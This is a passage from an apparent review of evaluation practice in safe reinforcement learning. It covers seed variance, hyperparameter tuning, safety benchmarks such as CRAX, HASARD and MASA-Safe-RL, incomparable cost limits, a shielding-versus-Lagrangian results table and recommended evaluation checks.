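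For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues measured how the uncertainty in their averages shrank as they added seeds. It fell quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. They chose ten seeds, with 128 test episodes for each policy, which is a sensible sample for estimating an average but a small one for finding rare bad runs.

Random seeds have made results unreliable throughout deep reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Henderson and colleagues changed only the seed and got learning curves that did not overlap. It also cites a 2021 analysis of a set of Atari tests, in which Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half the time, researchers who compared simple averages from five runs per game would find an improvement that did not exist.

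Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of runs before averaging. This makes sense for reward but is dangerous for safety, because it drops the worst runs, which a safety engineer most needs to see. If nine policies have a cost of 1 and the tenth has a cost of 100, the ordinary mean is 10.9 and the interquartile mean is 1.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the uncertainty from sampling test tasks separately from the uncertainty across training seeds. It gives an interval for the first and lists every seed's result for the second. In two environments, one method had a lower cost than the other in all three seeds. In the remaining environments, it did so in two of three seeds, which could easily happen by chance.

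### Reruns and tuning

Runs with the same seed may still give different results. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* warns that identically configured runs of its racing task can diverge substantially. In its driving tasks, repeated runs with the same seed varied about as much as runs with different seeds. A second laboratory could therefore use the published settings and still get a different safety record.

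Small design choices can matter as much as the choice of method. Goodall and Belardinelli took a Q-learning agent with a fixed penalty for violations and added a small signal to guide its learning. One version of the signal made the agent safer and increased its reward, while another led it to learn the safest possible behaviour and earn no reward. They conclude that slight changes in the cost or the penalty can upset the balance between task and safety.

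Researchers can easily favour a new method by accident, since they usually know their own method best and tune it most. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) warns that poorly reported tuning can distort evaluations. One remedy is to decide before the test how the settings will be chosen. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* does this for an agent with a constant cost penalty. Its rule selects the penalty with the fewest violations on the training tasks, among those that do not clearly reduce reward. No penalty qualified in one environment, which the paper reports along with the value it used instead.

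Public code helps others check such details. The MASA-Safe-RL environments are public, but Goodall and Belardinelli keep the code for their image experiments in a private branch and offer it on request.

### What the benchmarks test

Safety Gym's navigation tasks can use either lidar or camera images. Safety-Gymnasium adds more robots and tasks, including some with cameras. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy object that its camera tasks are essentially two-dimensional and that the hazards stand still or follow fixed paths. An agent can do well on these tasks with little ability to predict what others will do.

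Safety-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World and High-Dimensional Environments uses its own benchmark, HASARD, which has six tasks that an agent must learn from a first-person view of 160 by 120 pixels. In one, the agent fires rockets at distant moving targets and must predict where bystanders will be when the rocket lands. In another, it sets off explosive barrels without harming bystanders or itself. The designers made sure that an agent can always avoid all costs. The physics is crude, so success would not show that a method can control a real robot.

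CRAX covers physical control better. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty and measures safety by collisions, excessive speed or forbidden contact. In one task, a spider-like robot must keep one more leg off the ground at each level. Agents can receive either a list of measurements or 64-by-64-pixel images. Agents train up to 200 times faster on CRAX than on comparable benchmarks that run on ordinary processors, which makes it practical to repeat training with ten random seeds.

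A program checks the Atari properties of Giacobbe and colleagues by reading the number of lives, the score and the screen. Some of these properties are "minimal", meaning a player must satisfy them to score even 10% of the human level.

MASA-Safe-RL is the main benchmark here for rules that depend on the agent's history. *MASA Safe RL Docs* lists cost limits, probabilistic constraints, temporal-logic rules and tasks that combine reaching a goal with avoiding danger, and describes the library as being at a very early stage. The environments in the RECREG experiments have 20 to 8,124 states, and their automata have 2 to 22 states.

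MiniGridSafe is the collection of grid worlds that Pranger and Könighofer built for their shielding software. The software has an exact model of each grid, so it can compute the true risk of every action. Few benchmarks offer such a good check on a learned shield's estimates.

| Benchmark | Rules about history | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | No | Optional |
| Safety-Gymnasium | No | In some tasks |
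| Atari with the 2021 labels | No | Yes |
| MASA-Safe-RL | Yes | Not in the published tests |
| MiniGridSafe | Not in the published tests | Not in the published tests |
| HASARD | No | Yes |
| CRAX | No | Optional |

No benchmark in the table comes with both images and rules about history, so Goodall and Belardinelli had to write their own rules for *Seaquest* to test both at once.

### Which results can be compared

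Scores from different papers are seldom comparable, because researchers set different cost limits. The published commands for *SB-TRPO* (2025) use a limit of 0 on Safety-Gymnasium, while Huang and colleagues chose 2 for SafeDreamer. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses limits of 20 and 40 for the methods it compares. The same agent, with a cost of 15, would fail the first two limits and meet the other two.

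Comparisons are most useful when a single team runs every method under the same conditions. In CRAX, none of the seven safety methods was best across all tasks, and Tomilin and colleagues conclude that learning safe behaviour from images is still largely unsolved. This is consistent with SafeDreamer's near-zero costs from images, because the seven methods are model-free, while SafeDreamer used a world model and was tested on other tasks.

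Goodall and Belardinelli compared several safety methods on the same world-model agent, using camera images from Safety Gym. The table compares a Lagrangian penalty with approximate model-based shielding. Violations are per 1,000-step episode, and the figures after ± are standard errors over five training runs.

| Task | Reward, Lagrangian | Reward, shield | Violations, Lagrangian | Violations, shield |
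|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 19.1 ± 0.7 | 16.7 ± 2.6 | 11.1 ± 8.7 | 3.8 ± 3.5 |
| Point robot, harder course | 12.7 ± 1.6 | 6.4 ± 1.0 | 33.7 ± 11.2 | 12.6 ± 9.1 |
| Car robot | 11.2 ± 3.0 | 7.3 ± 3.5 | 44.4 ± 30.8 | 5.5 ± 3.9 |

The shield had fewer violations and less reward than the Lagrangian agent on all three tasks, but the runs varied so much that the difference in violations on any one task could be due to chance. On the first task, for example, the difference is 7.3 violations with a standard error of about 9.3. The only clear difference is in reward on the harder course, where the Lagrangian agent earned about twice as much.

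### Checks a sound evaluation needs

Measuring a shield's effect requires comparing the same agent with and without it. Under the first *Seaquest* rule, CPO had 23.9 violations per 10,000 steps, the world-model agent without any safety method had 5.3, and RECREG, which adds a shield, had 4.4. About 95% of the gap between CPO and RECREG therefore comes from the underlying agent. Researchers should also train an agent with the shield and then test it with the shield off. If violations return, the task policy has not learned to be safe, and any failure of the shield will be dangerous.

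The test also needs a task in which the agent can earn more by breaking the rule. Minimal Atari properties don't work for this, because any competent player has to satisfy them. The data buffer is a simple but good example, because ordinary Q-learning earned almost the best possible reward there and emptied the buffer in every episode.

The test should count violations using labels that the agent did not train on. Suppose a robot learns with a touch sensor that misses slow contact. It may learn to avoid hard bumps while still pushing gently against people, and a test with the same sensor would record no violations. An overhead camera or a human observer could catch the error. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about using a world model to evaluate an agent. The evaluation is worth little unless the model is sufficiently independent of the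 agent and covers the conditions in which the agent will operate. The paper adds that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety, since a planner may favor actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

Testers should change the conditions deliberately, for example by making a grid's tiles twice as slippery as in training or giving a robot a heavier load. They should report the results of each change separately, because an overall average would hide a failure that occurs only with the heavy load. The benchmark safe-control-gym includes such disturbances for a pole on a cart and a small drone, according to Ecosyste.ms' *safe-control-gym*, a copy of the project's description. The benchmark also provides the machines' equations of motion, so researchers can compare learned policies with conventional controllers on the same task.

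Evaluations often lack a comparison with a simple hand-written rule. For the data buffer, an engineer might write a one-line rule that refills it fast whenever it falls below a fixed level. Goodall and Belardinelli's published comparison includes only learning agents, some with shields, so it doesn't show whether any of them would beat that rule.
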